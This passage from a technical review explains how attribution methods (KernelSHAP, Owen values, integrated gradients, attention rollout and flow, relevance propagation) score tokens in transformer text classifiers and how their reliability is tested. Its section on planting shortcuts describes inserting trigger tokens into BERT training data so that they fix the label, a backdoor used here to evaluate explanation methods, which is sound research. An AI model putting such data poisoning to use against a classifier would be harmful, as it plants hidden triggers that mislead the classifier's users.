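where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. It also forces β₀ to equal the output for the fully masked text, and forces the other coefficients to sum to the difference between the full and masked outputs. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that with every subset included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. This holds even if the linear model fits badly. In the three-word example it misses four of the six partial texts by 1.5, yet all three coefficients are exact. KernelSHAP's error therefore comes from using only a sample of the subsets.

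The software draws subsets with probabilities proportional to these weights. For a 20-word text, it draws single-word subsets about five times as often as ten-word subsets, because a word's effect is clearest when almost all the other words are absent or almost all are present. Every run of the classifier helps to estimate all the scores, while a run in permutation sampling helps to estimate at most two.

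In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from census data and found that almost all of the error came from random variation rather than bias. They also derived an unbiased version whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of subsets, so halving the error takes four times as many subsets. Their experiments suggest that this also holds for ordinary KernelSHAP. Pairing each subset with its complement, the words it leaves out, reduced the variance further, much as pairing an ordering of the words with its reverse does. Mayer and Wüthrich proved in *Shapley Values* (2025) that paired KernelSHAP gives exact scores if no interaction involves more than two words.

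### Scoring passages before words

For text, the SHAP library normally cuts the input into two parts, cuts each part in two, and continues down to single tokens. It then divides the change in output between the first two parts as if they were two players, divides each part's score between its own halves, and so on. The resulting scores, called Owen values, are each word's average marginal contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group are added consecutively. If the cuts are even, a complete calculation takes on the order of n² runs instead of 2ⁿ.

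Owen values depend on how the text is split into groups of words. Suppose a classifier adds 1.2 to the log-odds only when "two", "thumbs" and "up" are all present. The Shapley value of each word is 0.4. If the split separates "two thumbs" from "up", then "up" gets 0.6, and "two" and "thumbs" get 0.3 each. For interactions between only two words, Owen and Shapley values agree.

Even n² runs are often too many, so the library may stop early and leave whole passages undivided. In a notebook on IMDB reviews, SHAP gave one passage of 82 tokens a single score of 1.306. When the library summarises scores over a dataset, it divides such a score equally among the tokens, so a spurious name in that passage would get 0.016, the same as each "the". An analyst looking for single words should raise the number of runs until the library splits such passages. The scheme draws no random subsets, so repeating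 the calculation gives the same scores, including any error from the cuts or from stopping early.

Zafar and colleagues used whole sentences as the players in SHAP's regression. They ran it ten times per text, on three datasets with four transformer classifiers each, and compared the highest-scoring quarter of the units between runs. The overlap between runs was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens across the 12 combinations. Part of this gain arises because texts with few sentences need no sampling. The budget was 2,048 subsets plus two per unit, which covers all 2,048 subsets of an 11-sentence text. An analyst can use sentence scores to find the right part of a long text, but not to isolate a spurious word.

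### How far the scores vary between runs

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured the sampling error at the budgets then in common use, between 25 and 2,000 subsets. They explained a fine-tuned BERT's predictions on 500 Yelp reviews and 500 MNLI sentence pairs. They ran each method with five random seeds and compared the resulting rankings of the tokens:

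| Method | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: shared tokens in top five | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: shared tokens in top five | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 subsets | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.4 |
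| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.5 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128.1 |

With 200 subsets, two runs on the same Yelp review that differed only in random seed shared about one of their top five tokens. A developer who relied on a single run could easily have investigated the wrong word. The rank correlation probably exaggerates the problem, because it counts every token equally and the order of the many tokens with scores near zero hardly matters. Top-five overlap is more relevant to a search for influential words, but on Yelp it was also poor below several thousand subsets.

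Permutation sampling seems far more stable than KernelSHAP with 200 or 2,000 subsets, but it also runs the classifier many more times. Each of its 25 samples is an ordering of the tokens and needs one run per token, so a 150-token review takes about 3,750 runs. With 8,000 subsets, KernelSHAP took less time than permutation sampling on both datasets and agreed better on the top five tokens. The study is good evidence that small samples are unreliable, but it does not show that KernelSHAP is the worse method.

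Agreement also fell as texts grew longer, partly because 25 subsets cannot determine the scores of 150 tokens. The decline was already clear at 20 tokens. On Yelp with 25 subsets, the mean squared difference between two sets of scores, a common measure of error, was close to zero even though the rankings were almost unrelated. Yang and colleagues replaced missing words with [PAD], which may have made the outputs more erratic than [MASK] would, so the exact figures may not apply to other baselines.

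### Predicting the scores in one pass

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained another BERT model to predict the scores directly from the text, a method called amortisation. They trained it on texts already scored by permutation sampling with 25 orders. The new model took less than 50 milliseconds per text, about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 subsets. On Yelp, its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with those from permutation sampling, compared with 0.51 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets. On MNLI, its correlation was lower than KernelSHAP's, at 0.42 against 0.60.

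The speed-up excludes preparation time. About 5,000 scored reviews were enough for good results on Yelp, but scoring them at 184 seconds each would take more than ten days on one processor. The method therefore saves time only if the analyst has many more texts to explain. A trained model always gives the same scores for the same text, but the scores from models trained from different random starts correlated at only about 0.77.

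Amortisation has a more serious weakness in a search for spurious words. The amortised model learns which words usually matter, and Yang and colleagues note that it may miss infrequent tokens. Many spurious words are names or other rare tokens, so it is likely to overlook them. On Yelp, the model's predictions alone gave a correlation of 0.61, three sampled orders per text alone gave 0.60, and combining the two gave 0.69. The combination should help with rare words, because the sampling uses the classifier itself.

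Seq2SHAP, an explainer for models that process images and text, reduces the computation needed for preparation. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* describes how it learns from noisy KernelSHAP estimates, relying on random errors to average out over many training examples. Seq2SHAP is 187 times faster than KernelSHAP, and the same training method could reduce the computation that amortisation requires for text classifiers.

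### What newer estimators improve

Recent estimators get more accuracy from the same number of runs. Many of them build an approximation h to the value function, choose it so that its own Shapley values are easy to compute, and use the sampled outputs to correct those values. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many older estimators, including KernelSHAP, implicitly do the same. For one word, the error is roughly

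mean squared error ≈ Var[ γ(S) × (v(S) − h(S)) ] / m

where m is the number of sampled subsets and γ(S) is a weight that depends on the Shapley formula and the sampling probabilities. Only the part of v that h misses contributes to the error. KernelSHAP's h is a linear model, which misses every interaction. RegressionMSR, an estimator from 2025, uses decision trees instead and can capture many of them.

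Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found that Shapley values depend only on the odd part of the value function. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, [v(S) − v(S′)] / 2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(S′)] / 2, where S′ is the complement of S. Sampling subsets in complementary pairs separates the two parts in the regression, which explains why pairing helps. Their estimator, OddSHAP, uses decision trees to find the strongest interactions that affect the odd part and adds them to the regression.

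OddSHAP and the other estimators were tested on eight tasks, one of which used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 14-token excerpts from IMDB reviews. A text this short has only 16,384 subsets, so its Shapley values can be computed exactly. With 1,440 runs per method, the mean squared error was an eighth of permutation sampling's for LeverageSHAP (an improved KernelSHAP), about a thirteenth for OddSHAP and a twentieth for RegressionMSR. Permutation sampling would need about 20 times as many runs to match RegressionMSR, so its apparent lead in the Yelp experiment disappears when every method gets the same number of runs. OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight tasks, but RegressionMSR had a lower error on the IMDB excerpts.

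These estimators fix their sampling scheme in advance. ShapleyOG (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's outputs so far to choose the next pair of subsets, picking the pair that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Over 14 tasks, it matched OddSHAP's accuracy with up to about half as many runs. An earlier estimator of this kind needed 18 hours of computation, apart from running the model, on a task with 101 inputs. ShapleyOG cut this to less than a minute. The extra computation is worthwhile when each model run takes a tenth of a second or more, but at a hundredth of a second OddSHAP reached the same accuracy sooner. ShapleyOG therefore suits slow prompted models better than small encoders. On the IMDB excerpts, its average rank among seven estimators was 2.9 with 256 runs and 1.7 with 8,192 runs, which is half of all the subsets.

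Liu and colleagues' estimator, EASE, uses a fifth of its runs to learn which subset sizes to sample most. On six real-world tasks it had the lowest error over most of the range of numbers of runs, but none of the tasks involved text. There is also no evidence for full-length reviews, because no one can compute their exact Shapley values for comparison. For an encoder, paired KernelSHAP or RegressionMSR with several thousand runs is a reasonable choice, provided the analyst measures the remaining error.

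### Standard errors and stopping rules

Permutation sampling provides a standard error with no extra runs. If a word's marginal contributions in m independent orders have the mean φ̂ and the standard deviation s, then

standard error = s / √m

and an approximate 95% interval is φ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors. The contributions of "good" in the three-word example have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 25 orders the standard error is 0.3, so an estimate of 0.5 has an interval from about −0.1 to 1.1, which leaves the sign open. With 100 orders the interval narrows to between 0.2 and 0.8. If the analyst also runs each order in reverse, the two contributions in a pair are not independent. The average of each pair should then count as one observation, with m as the number of pairs.

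KernelSHAP fits a regression and doesn't produce a list of marginal contributions, so its standard errors usually come from the bootstrap. The analyst resamples the evaluated subsets with replacement many times, refits the regression each time, and takes the standard deviation of each coefficient across the fits. This needs no further runs of the classifier. Subsets that were drawn in pairs should be resampled in pairs. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes never drawing the same subset twice, which allows variance formulas for finite populations. The method's accuracy was similar to that of the existing package shapr.

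*shapr* (2025) describes a stopping rule that adds subsets in rounds. After each round, the software divides the largest standard error by the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and it stops when the result falls below a threshold. Covert and Lee suggest 0.01. In the three-word example the gap is 3.5, so the standard error would have to fall to 0.035, which takes about 1,840 random orders. This is much stricter than a search for influential words requires. A standard error of 0.1 would usually be enough, and the number of orders needed to reach it follows from a first round:

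orders needed = orders so far × (current standard error / target)²

If 25 orders give a standard error of 0.3, a target of 0.1 takes 225.

Sometimes the analyst only needs to know which words score highest. *SHAP@k* (2023) addresses this problem with confidence intervals. To find the top five words, for example, the analyst could stop sampling when the intervals of the five leading words no longer overlap with those of any other word. The intervals of two words with nearly equal scores may never separate, so this rule also needs a maximum number of runs.

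Stopping as soon as a word's interval excludes zero is risky, because each repeated check is another chance of a false result. Setting the required precision in advance is safer. Even then, about ten of the 95% intervals in a 200-word review will miss their true values, so a word with a surprising value is worth a second run with a new seed.

Several thousand runs are usually justified to explain a single puzzling prediction. Fewer runs per text may be enough for an average over a dataset, because independent sampling errors partly cancel between texts. The standard error covers only the error from the choice of orders or subsets. If [MASK] shifts the classifier towards one label, more sampling will only give a more precise estimate of a distorted score.

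## Scores from gradients, attention and relevance propagation

Shapley estimates require only the classifier's outputs, but thousands of them for each text. An analyst who also has the classifier's weights can score every token from one or a few runs. At the speeds Yang and colleagues measured, KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets would take more than nine days to score 25,000 reviews one at a time, while a simple gradient method should take less than an hour. But the faster scores measure different things, and some are only loosely related to the prediction.

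### Gradients

Gradient methods start from the embeddings, the vectors that a transformer looks up for its tokens before the first layer. In the standard version of BERT, each embedding has 768 numbers. The gradient of the output f with respect to one embedding also has 768 numbers, each giving the rate at which f changes as the corresponding number in the embedding increases. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all tokens in one backward pass. The analyst then has to reduce each token's gradient to a single score.

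The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is never negative, so a high value for "Spielberg" shows that the output is sensitive to the name but not which label the name makes more likely. Still, Bastings and colleagues found planted words in BERT more reliably with the gradient norm than with the other methods they tested.

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products. The score, which can be positive or negative, estimates how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

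That assumption fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose a word has a strength x, which is 0 when the word is absent and 3 when it is present, and the log-odds are

f(x) = 4 tanh(x)

BERT applies the tanh function, which rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, to the summary vector just before the final layer. If the log-odds are 4 tanh(x) and a word moves x from 0 to 3, the word raises the log-odds from 0 to 3.98. But the slope at x = 3 is only 0.04, so gradient times input gives the word a score of 0.12. The word would look unimportant by both this score and the gradient norm.

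*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which avoid the problem by averaging the slope over the whole path from a baseline to the real input. If xᵢ is the embedding of token i and bᵢ is its baseline embedding, the score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where the dot again means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. As α goes from 0 to 1, all the tokens move together in a straight line from their baselines to their real embeddings. At each point, the tokens' separate contributions add up to the rate at which f is changing, so over the whole path they add up to the total change:

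Σ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(b)

This property is called completeness, and it corresponds to the efficiency axiom for Shapley values.

Software approximates the integral with an average over a number of steps. In the tanh example, taking the slope at the end of each step gives 2.00 with 3 steps, 3.78 with 30 and 3.96 with 300, compared with the exact answer of 3.98. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. An analyst can check whether there are enough steps by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(b).

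The three-word example shows how these methods relate to Shapley values. Suppose each word can be present at any strength between 0 and 1, and the log-odds are

−n + 2g + s − 3ng

for strengths n of "not", g of "good" and s of "Spielberg". With all three at full strength, gradient times input gives −4, −1 and 1, the same scores as leave-one-out. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give −2.5, 0.5 and 1, which are the Shapley values. The agreement holds whenever the output is linear in each word's strength while the other words stay fixed. A transformer's output is not, so integrated gradients and Shapley values generally differ in real classifiers, even with the same baseline.

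Integrated gradients also satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes them as the only method that satisfies this and certain other axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It gives four sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of attribution methods, but no such axioms determine the baseline.

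The usual baselines for integrated gradients are a vector of zeros, the average embedding, and the embedding of [MASK], [PAD] or the unknown token. The choice matters a great deal on BERT. With a zero baseline, Bastings and colleagues got the same results from integrated gradients as from plain gradient times input, whether they took 100 steps or 1,000. The cause is probably layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. BERT applies it immediately after the embedding lookup, so halving an embedding makes almost no difference to the later layers. The output is therefore nearly constant along the path, with a slope close to zero, except where the embeddings are very close to zero. A [MASK] baseline avoids this, although the points on the path are still blends of [MASK] and a real word, and the network was never trained on such blends.

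It also matters whether the analyst explains probabilities or logits. For a two-class model with a single output, converting the logit to a probability multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, p(1 − p), so their ranking stays the same. With integrated gradients, this factor varies along the path, and points where p is near 0 or 1 contribute very little. This fits the finding by Bastings and colleagues that the choice between probabilities and logits affected only integrated gradients.

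### Attention weights

Attention-based scores use the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Each layer has several attention units, called heads, working in parallel. In each head, a token has one weight for every token in the text, and these weights are positive and sum to 1. The classifier bases its decision on the start marker's final vector, so the simplest score for a word is the start marker's weight on that word, averaged over heads.

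Raw attention weights are a poor score for several reasons. They are the same whichever label is being explained, and they cannot be negative, so "dull" and "delightful" could have equal weights. A token's contribution is its weight times a value vector computed from the token, so a large weight on a tiny vector adds little. In the later layers, the vector at the position of "good" already contains information from other words. Finally, much of the computation bypasses attention. Residual connections add each token's previous vector to the output of the attention step, and feed-forward blocks then transform each vector separately.

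Attention rollout, proposed in 2020, deals with the mixing between layers. It averages the weights over heads, combines the resulting matrix A with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results from all layers:

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I, rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Suppose the attention weight from the start marker to "good" is 0.6 in layer 2, and the weight from "good" to "not" is 0.5 in layer 1. Rollout halves both weights to account for the residual connection, so this route adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to the score of "not". The method still leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, and it assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally.

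*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) measured how much these omissions matter by comparing several versions of rollout with gradient-times-input scores, using BERT fine-tuned on SST-2. The rank correlation was −0.24 for standard rollout, 0.44 with the lengths of the weighted value vectors in place of the attention weights, and 0.73 with the actual residual connections as well. Adding the first of the two normalisations in each layer lowered it to −0.21, but adding both raised it to 0.77. Gradient times input is itself an attribution method, so these correlations show agreement between methods rather than faithfulness. A masking test in *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) found a much smaller difference between GlobEnc and rollout. When the highest-scoring 10 to 90% of tokens were masked on SST-2, the predicted label's probability fell by an average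 of 0.373 for GlobEnc and 0.322 for rollout. Rollout did slightly better on IMDB.

### Attention flow and Shapley values

Attention flow treats the network as a system of pipes whose capacities are the attention weights. It computes the largest total flow that can pass between the input tokens and the output, and scores each token by the amount that passes through it. The smallest weight along a path limits the flow through that path, whereas rollout multiplies the weights.

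Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, prove that attention flow scores are Shapley values if all the players are tokens in the same layer and v(S) is the total flow through the tokens in S. They compute the flow only once, for the whole text, so adding a token to S always raises v(S) by that token's flow, whichever tokens are already in S. The token's flow is therefore its Shapley value.

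This result is weak because the same construction would turn any list of numbers into Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values, but they assume that when a token is missing, the remaining tokens receive its attention. If the weights stayed fixed and v(S) were their sum over the tokens in S, raw weights would also be Shapley values. In either case, the scores divide up an amount of attention, not the classifier's log-odds.

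Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also found that the largest flow is often not unique. Suppose two words each have a pipe of capacity 0.6 to a token that can pass on only 0.8. The total is 0.8 whether the first word supplies 0.6 and the second 0.2 or the reverse, so the words have no definite scores. They add a penalty that grows as any pipe approaches empty or full, which leaves a single best solution. Here, each word supplies 0.4.

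They also replaced the capacities with the product of each attention weight and its gradient, setting negative products to zero. The gradient measures how much the output would change if the weight increased, so the scores depend on the label. In their masking test, this version lowered the predicted label's probability by 0.498 on IMDB, compared with 0.367 for KernelSHAP and 0.313 for attention flow based on the weights alone. It was also the best of 16 methods on SST-2, Amazon reviews and AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, though its lead on Amazon and AG News was tiny. On Yelp, two other methods did better. The improvement over attention flow based on the weights alone comes mostly from the gradients, since that method did worse on IMDB than raw attention.

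Eggen and colleagues also combine attention and gradients, but with less computation. They multiply every attention weight by its gradient, set negative gradients to zero, and average over all layers and heads. This gives a table M with an entry for each pair of tokens, which they use to build value functions. One adds up the entries that link the start marker to the words in S. Another adds up the entries that link the words in S to one another, so that two words share the value of each link between them. Neither requires sampling, and the whole calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

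Eggen and colleagues tested these scores on three BERT classifiers by masking the top-ranked tokens and measuring the fall in the output:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Start-marker attention, no gradients | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Start-marker attention with gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Links between words, with gradients | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
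| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

In a masking test, the start-marker scores with gradients matched SHAP on SST-2 and beat it on IMDB, even though SHAP itself works by hiding words and so should have an advantage. SHAP did better on IMDB in another test, which kept only the top-ranked tokens and checked how well they preserved the output.

This success seems to come from weighting the start marker's attention by the gradient. The Shapley formula does not explain it, because the value function based on the start marker is a plain sum, and its Shapley values are therefore just the entries of M up to a constant factor, as Eggen and colleagues acknowledge. The value function based on links between words involves interactions, and it did worse on all three datasets. Because these scores leave out negative gradients, they may fail to show a word that counts against the predicted label, and the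 analyst has to explain the other label to find it.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output, usually a logit, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the relevance it has received among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For an ordinary linear layer, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢ wᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) ] Rⱼ

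where xᵢ wᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to neuron j, zⱼ is the sum of the contributions, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If three inputs contribute 4, −2 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 6, they receive 8, −4 and 2. The total is still 6. This is the conservation rule, which requires the relevance in every layer to sum to the output. At the bottom, the analyst adds up the relevance of each token's embedding entries to get a signed score.

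Transformers contain operations that this rule does not cover. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons why simple gradient explanations are unreliable. Layer normalisation cancels changes in a vector's size, so a straightforward linear approximation assigns over 99% of the relevance to a constant term instead of the tokens. Normalisation causes the same problem for integrated gradients with a zero baseline. The paper's method treats the number that the vector is divided by as fixed, so that the relevance passes through unchanged. It also treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. Later papers call this method CP-LRP.

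*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rule for normalisation but also propagates relevance through the attention weights. Where the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each factor gets half the relevance, which is its Shapley value when the baseline is zero. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax that produced the weight. The softmax gives equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so *AttnLRP* lets a constant term absorb part of the relevance at this step. The final scores therefore sum only approximately to the output.

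"AttnLRP: Attention-Aware Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers" tested the scores on a LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters that classified IMDB reviews. The test replaced tokens from most to least relevant, then in reverse order, and measured the area between the two output curves. Random scores get about zero. AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72, integrated gradients 1.23, gradient times input 0.12 and attention rollout −0.64. KernelSHAP was left out because it required too much computation.

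CP-LRP may work just as well as AttnLRP on smaller encoders. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with leave-one-out on BERT. The correlation on SST was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, but on IMDB the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The paper attributes much of AttnLRP's error to the softmax rule. However, leave-one-out is a questionable standard, since it scored only 3.14 in the paper's masking test on IMDB, against 6.75 for CP-LRP and 6.36 for AttnLRP. In a long review full of praise, removing any one word changes the prediction little, so leave-one-out ranks the words badly.

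You et al. also prove that AttnLRP lacks implementation invariance. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, AttnLRP assigns 12 to the last factor and 6 to each of the others. If the network computes 2 × (3 × 4), the first factor gets 12 and the others get 6 each. With a zero baseline, each factor's Shapley value is 8 under either grouping. In two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders, AttnLRP's scores correlated at 0.79. An ordinary transformer does not allow such regrouping because a softmax separates the multiplications, so the size of this error in BERT is unknown.

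Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP lose the relevance that belongs to a token's position. BERT adds a position vector to each token's word embedding, while many newer models encode positions inside the attention layers. Bakish and colleagues derive rules for both designs and add the position's share of relevance to the token's score. On LLaMA 2 fine-tuned on IMDB, this raised one masking score only from 0.779 to 0.796. Their final scores keep only positive relevance, so they no longer show which words count against the prediction, and they no longer add up to the model's output. For finding spurious words, this loss probably outweighs the small gain.

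Relevance propagation used to require special code for each architecture, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early transformer versions skipped the feed-forward blocks. The method has since become easier to apply. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes relevance as the input times a modified gradient, in a single backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which works directly on the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for backpropagation.

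### Comparing the families

The table compares the main methods with KernelSHAP. Unlike KernelSHAP, they need access to the network's internals, so they don't work on closed models.

| Method | Signed? | Cost per text | Access needed | What the scores sum to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | No | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | Weights | Nothing meaningful |
| Gradient times input | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights | Not the output, in general |
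| Integrated gradients | Yes | About 20 to 300 of each | Weights | Output minus baseline output |
| Attention rollout | No | 1 forward | Attention weights | 1 |
| Attention flow | No | 1 forward, plus an optimisation | Attention weights | Total flow |
| Start-marker attention with gradients | Positive only | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights | Total of the attention-based value function |
| AttnLRP | Yes | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | Weights | Approximately the output |
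| KernelSHAP | Yes | Thousands of forward | Outputs only | Output minus fully masked output |

Unlike KernelSHAP, methods based on gradients, attention or relevance give the same scores on every run, so rerunning them cannot reveal errors such as those caused by saturated gradients. To check a word that one of these faster methods singles out, the analyst can compute Shapley values for a few dozen texts that contain it. This check will not find words that the faster method missed, so it is also worth computing Shapley values for a random sample of texts.

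## Do the methods find a word the model is known to rely on?

Bastings and colleagues used several methods to explain a BERT classifier's prediction for a sentence from SST-2. The gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspects that the classifier links actors' names with a label could not tell from these scores whether that is true. The methods may disagree partly because the gradient norm has no sign, so a word that counts heavily against the prediction can have both a large norm and a very low signed score. However, this would not explain the middling score from integrated gradients.

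Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a model and a person can reach the same answer for different reasons. Agreement with human judgement therefore cannot settle which method is right. Most people would say that "eastwood" has no bearing on whether a review is positive, so they would prefer the methods that give it a low score, even if the classifier relies on the name.

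Masking tests compare the scores with the model's behavior instead of people's judgments, but they can also be wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains either of two words, and a review contains both. Removing one word doesn't change the label, so the word appears useless in the test, although it matters as much as the other. Zhou and colleagues note a similar flaw in retraining without the top-ranked words. If the retrained model does just as well using a different word, the test rejects a correct attribution. A better test needs a classifier known in advance to rely on particular words.

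### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues create such a classifier by planting a shortcut in its training data. For the simplest shortcut, they add two new tokens, #0 and #1, to the vocabulary. They copy a random sample of the training texts, insert one of the tokens at a random position in each copy, and set the label to match the token, regardless of the text's content. The copies make the training data 20% larger, which is enough for the classifier to learn the shortcut without getting much worse at classifying ordinary texts.

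They then train two classifiers of the same design, one on the mixed data and one on the original data, and test both on texts that all contain the shortcut. The BERT classifiers trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. Those trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing, because nothing else in the texts predicts the label. These results show that the classifiers trained on the mixed data rely on the planted tokens. On unmodified test texts, their accuracy was at most 0.6 points lower on average than that of the classifiers trained on the original data, so they are otherwise ordinary classifiers.

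The last step is to score every token and see where the planted ones rank. The main measure is precision, the share of the top k tokens that are planted, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the list an analyst must read to find all the planted tokens.

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut. In the first, a single token determines the label. In the second, called token in context, #0 or #1 determines the label only if a specific other token is also in the text. In the third, called ordered pair, #0 and #1 are both in the text and whichever comes first determines the label. The two-token types imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10". To prevent one token alone from predicting the label, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary training texts without changing their labels.

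The table shows the precision of each method for BERT. Each range covers three datasets: SST-2, IMDB, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples, [UNK] | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
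| Integrated gradients, [PAD] baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.27–0.47 | 0.14–0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Average of the gradient's entries | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |

On BERT, the gradient norm found nearly all the planted tokens. Its lowest precision, 0.87, was for tokens in context on IMDB, which has much longer texts than SST-2. The gradient norm did worse on an LSTM, an older design that processes text in sequence. Its precision there was only about 0.5 in six of the nine tests, while gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy.

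The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. On IMDB's single-token shortcut, it was 0.99 with [MASK] and 0.28 with [PAD]. LIME was almost perfect for single tokens but missed many of the pairs. Its precision for ordered pairs on IMDB fell from 0.71 with 3,000 samples to 0.44 with 100.

LIME also worked better in most tests when it replaced words with the unknown token instead of [MASK], for instance 0.88 against 0.62 for tokens in context on SST-2. This is probably because fine-tuning had sometimes replaced words with the unknown token but never with [MASK], which fits the finding by Hase and colleagues that a classifier handles incomplete texts better after training on them. A placeholder used in fine-tuning is therefore probably a better choice than [MASK] if the classifier wasn't fine-tuned with [MASK].

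These results come from a single training run per classifier, so small differences mean little. The planted shortcuts are also unusually easy to detect, because a new token that always determines the label should stand out far more than a director's name that shifts the log-odds slightly and competes with words like "dull". A method that fails this test is unlikely to find spurious words that occur naturally in the data, but one that passes may still miss them.

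### Evidence on Shapley values

Bastings and colleagues did not test KernelSHAP or any other Shapley method. In theory, Shapley values should handle the two-token shortcuts well, because they split an effect that requires both tokens equally between the two. Later experiments with SHAP are encouraging, but they measure somewhat different things.

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted terms in Yelp reviews, which have five labels numbered 0 to 4, and averaged BERT's SHAP values over 100 test reviews that contained them. The planted terms had relatively large positive values for label 4 and relatively large negative values for label 0, which matched the correlation in the training data. When the correlation was weaker, the values were smaller. Faithful scores should behave this way, and their signs provide information that the gradient norm doesn't. But an average over 100 reviews doesn't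 show how often the planted term ranked first in an individual review.

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) used a pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring part of a text is where the evidence for the prediction is known to be. SHAP did best, significantly better than Anchor, a method that looks for a few words sufficient to fix the prediction. LIME did no better than random scores. But in a masking test on the same detectors, masking LIME's top words lowered accuracy slightly faster than masking SHAP's, until about ten words were masked. On texts that the detectors had misclassified, neither method did better than removing words at random. The choice of test can therefore reverse a ranking of methods, which is a good reason to prefer tests with a known answer.

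Zhou and colleagues had earlier run a test of this kind on photographs of birds. They gave the photographs random labels, so that the birds no longer predicted the labels, and then altered the images in one class, for example by adding a watermark. A model with an accuracy above 95% must rely on the altered region. SHAP was the best of five methods, but when the altered region covered 40% of the image, that region received only 69% of SHAP's total attribution on average, compared with 40% for random scores and nearly 100% for ideal ones.

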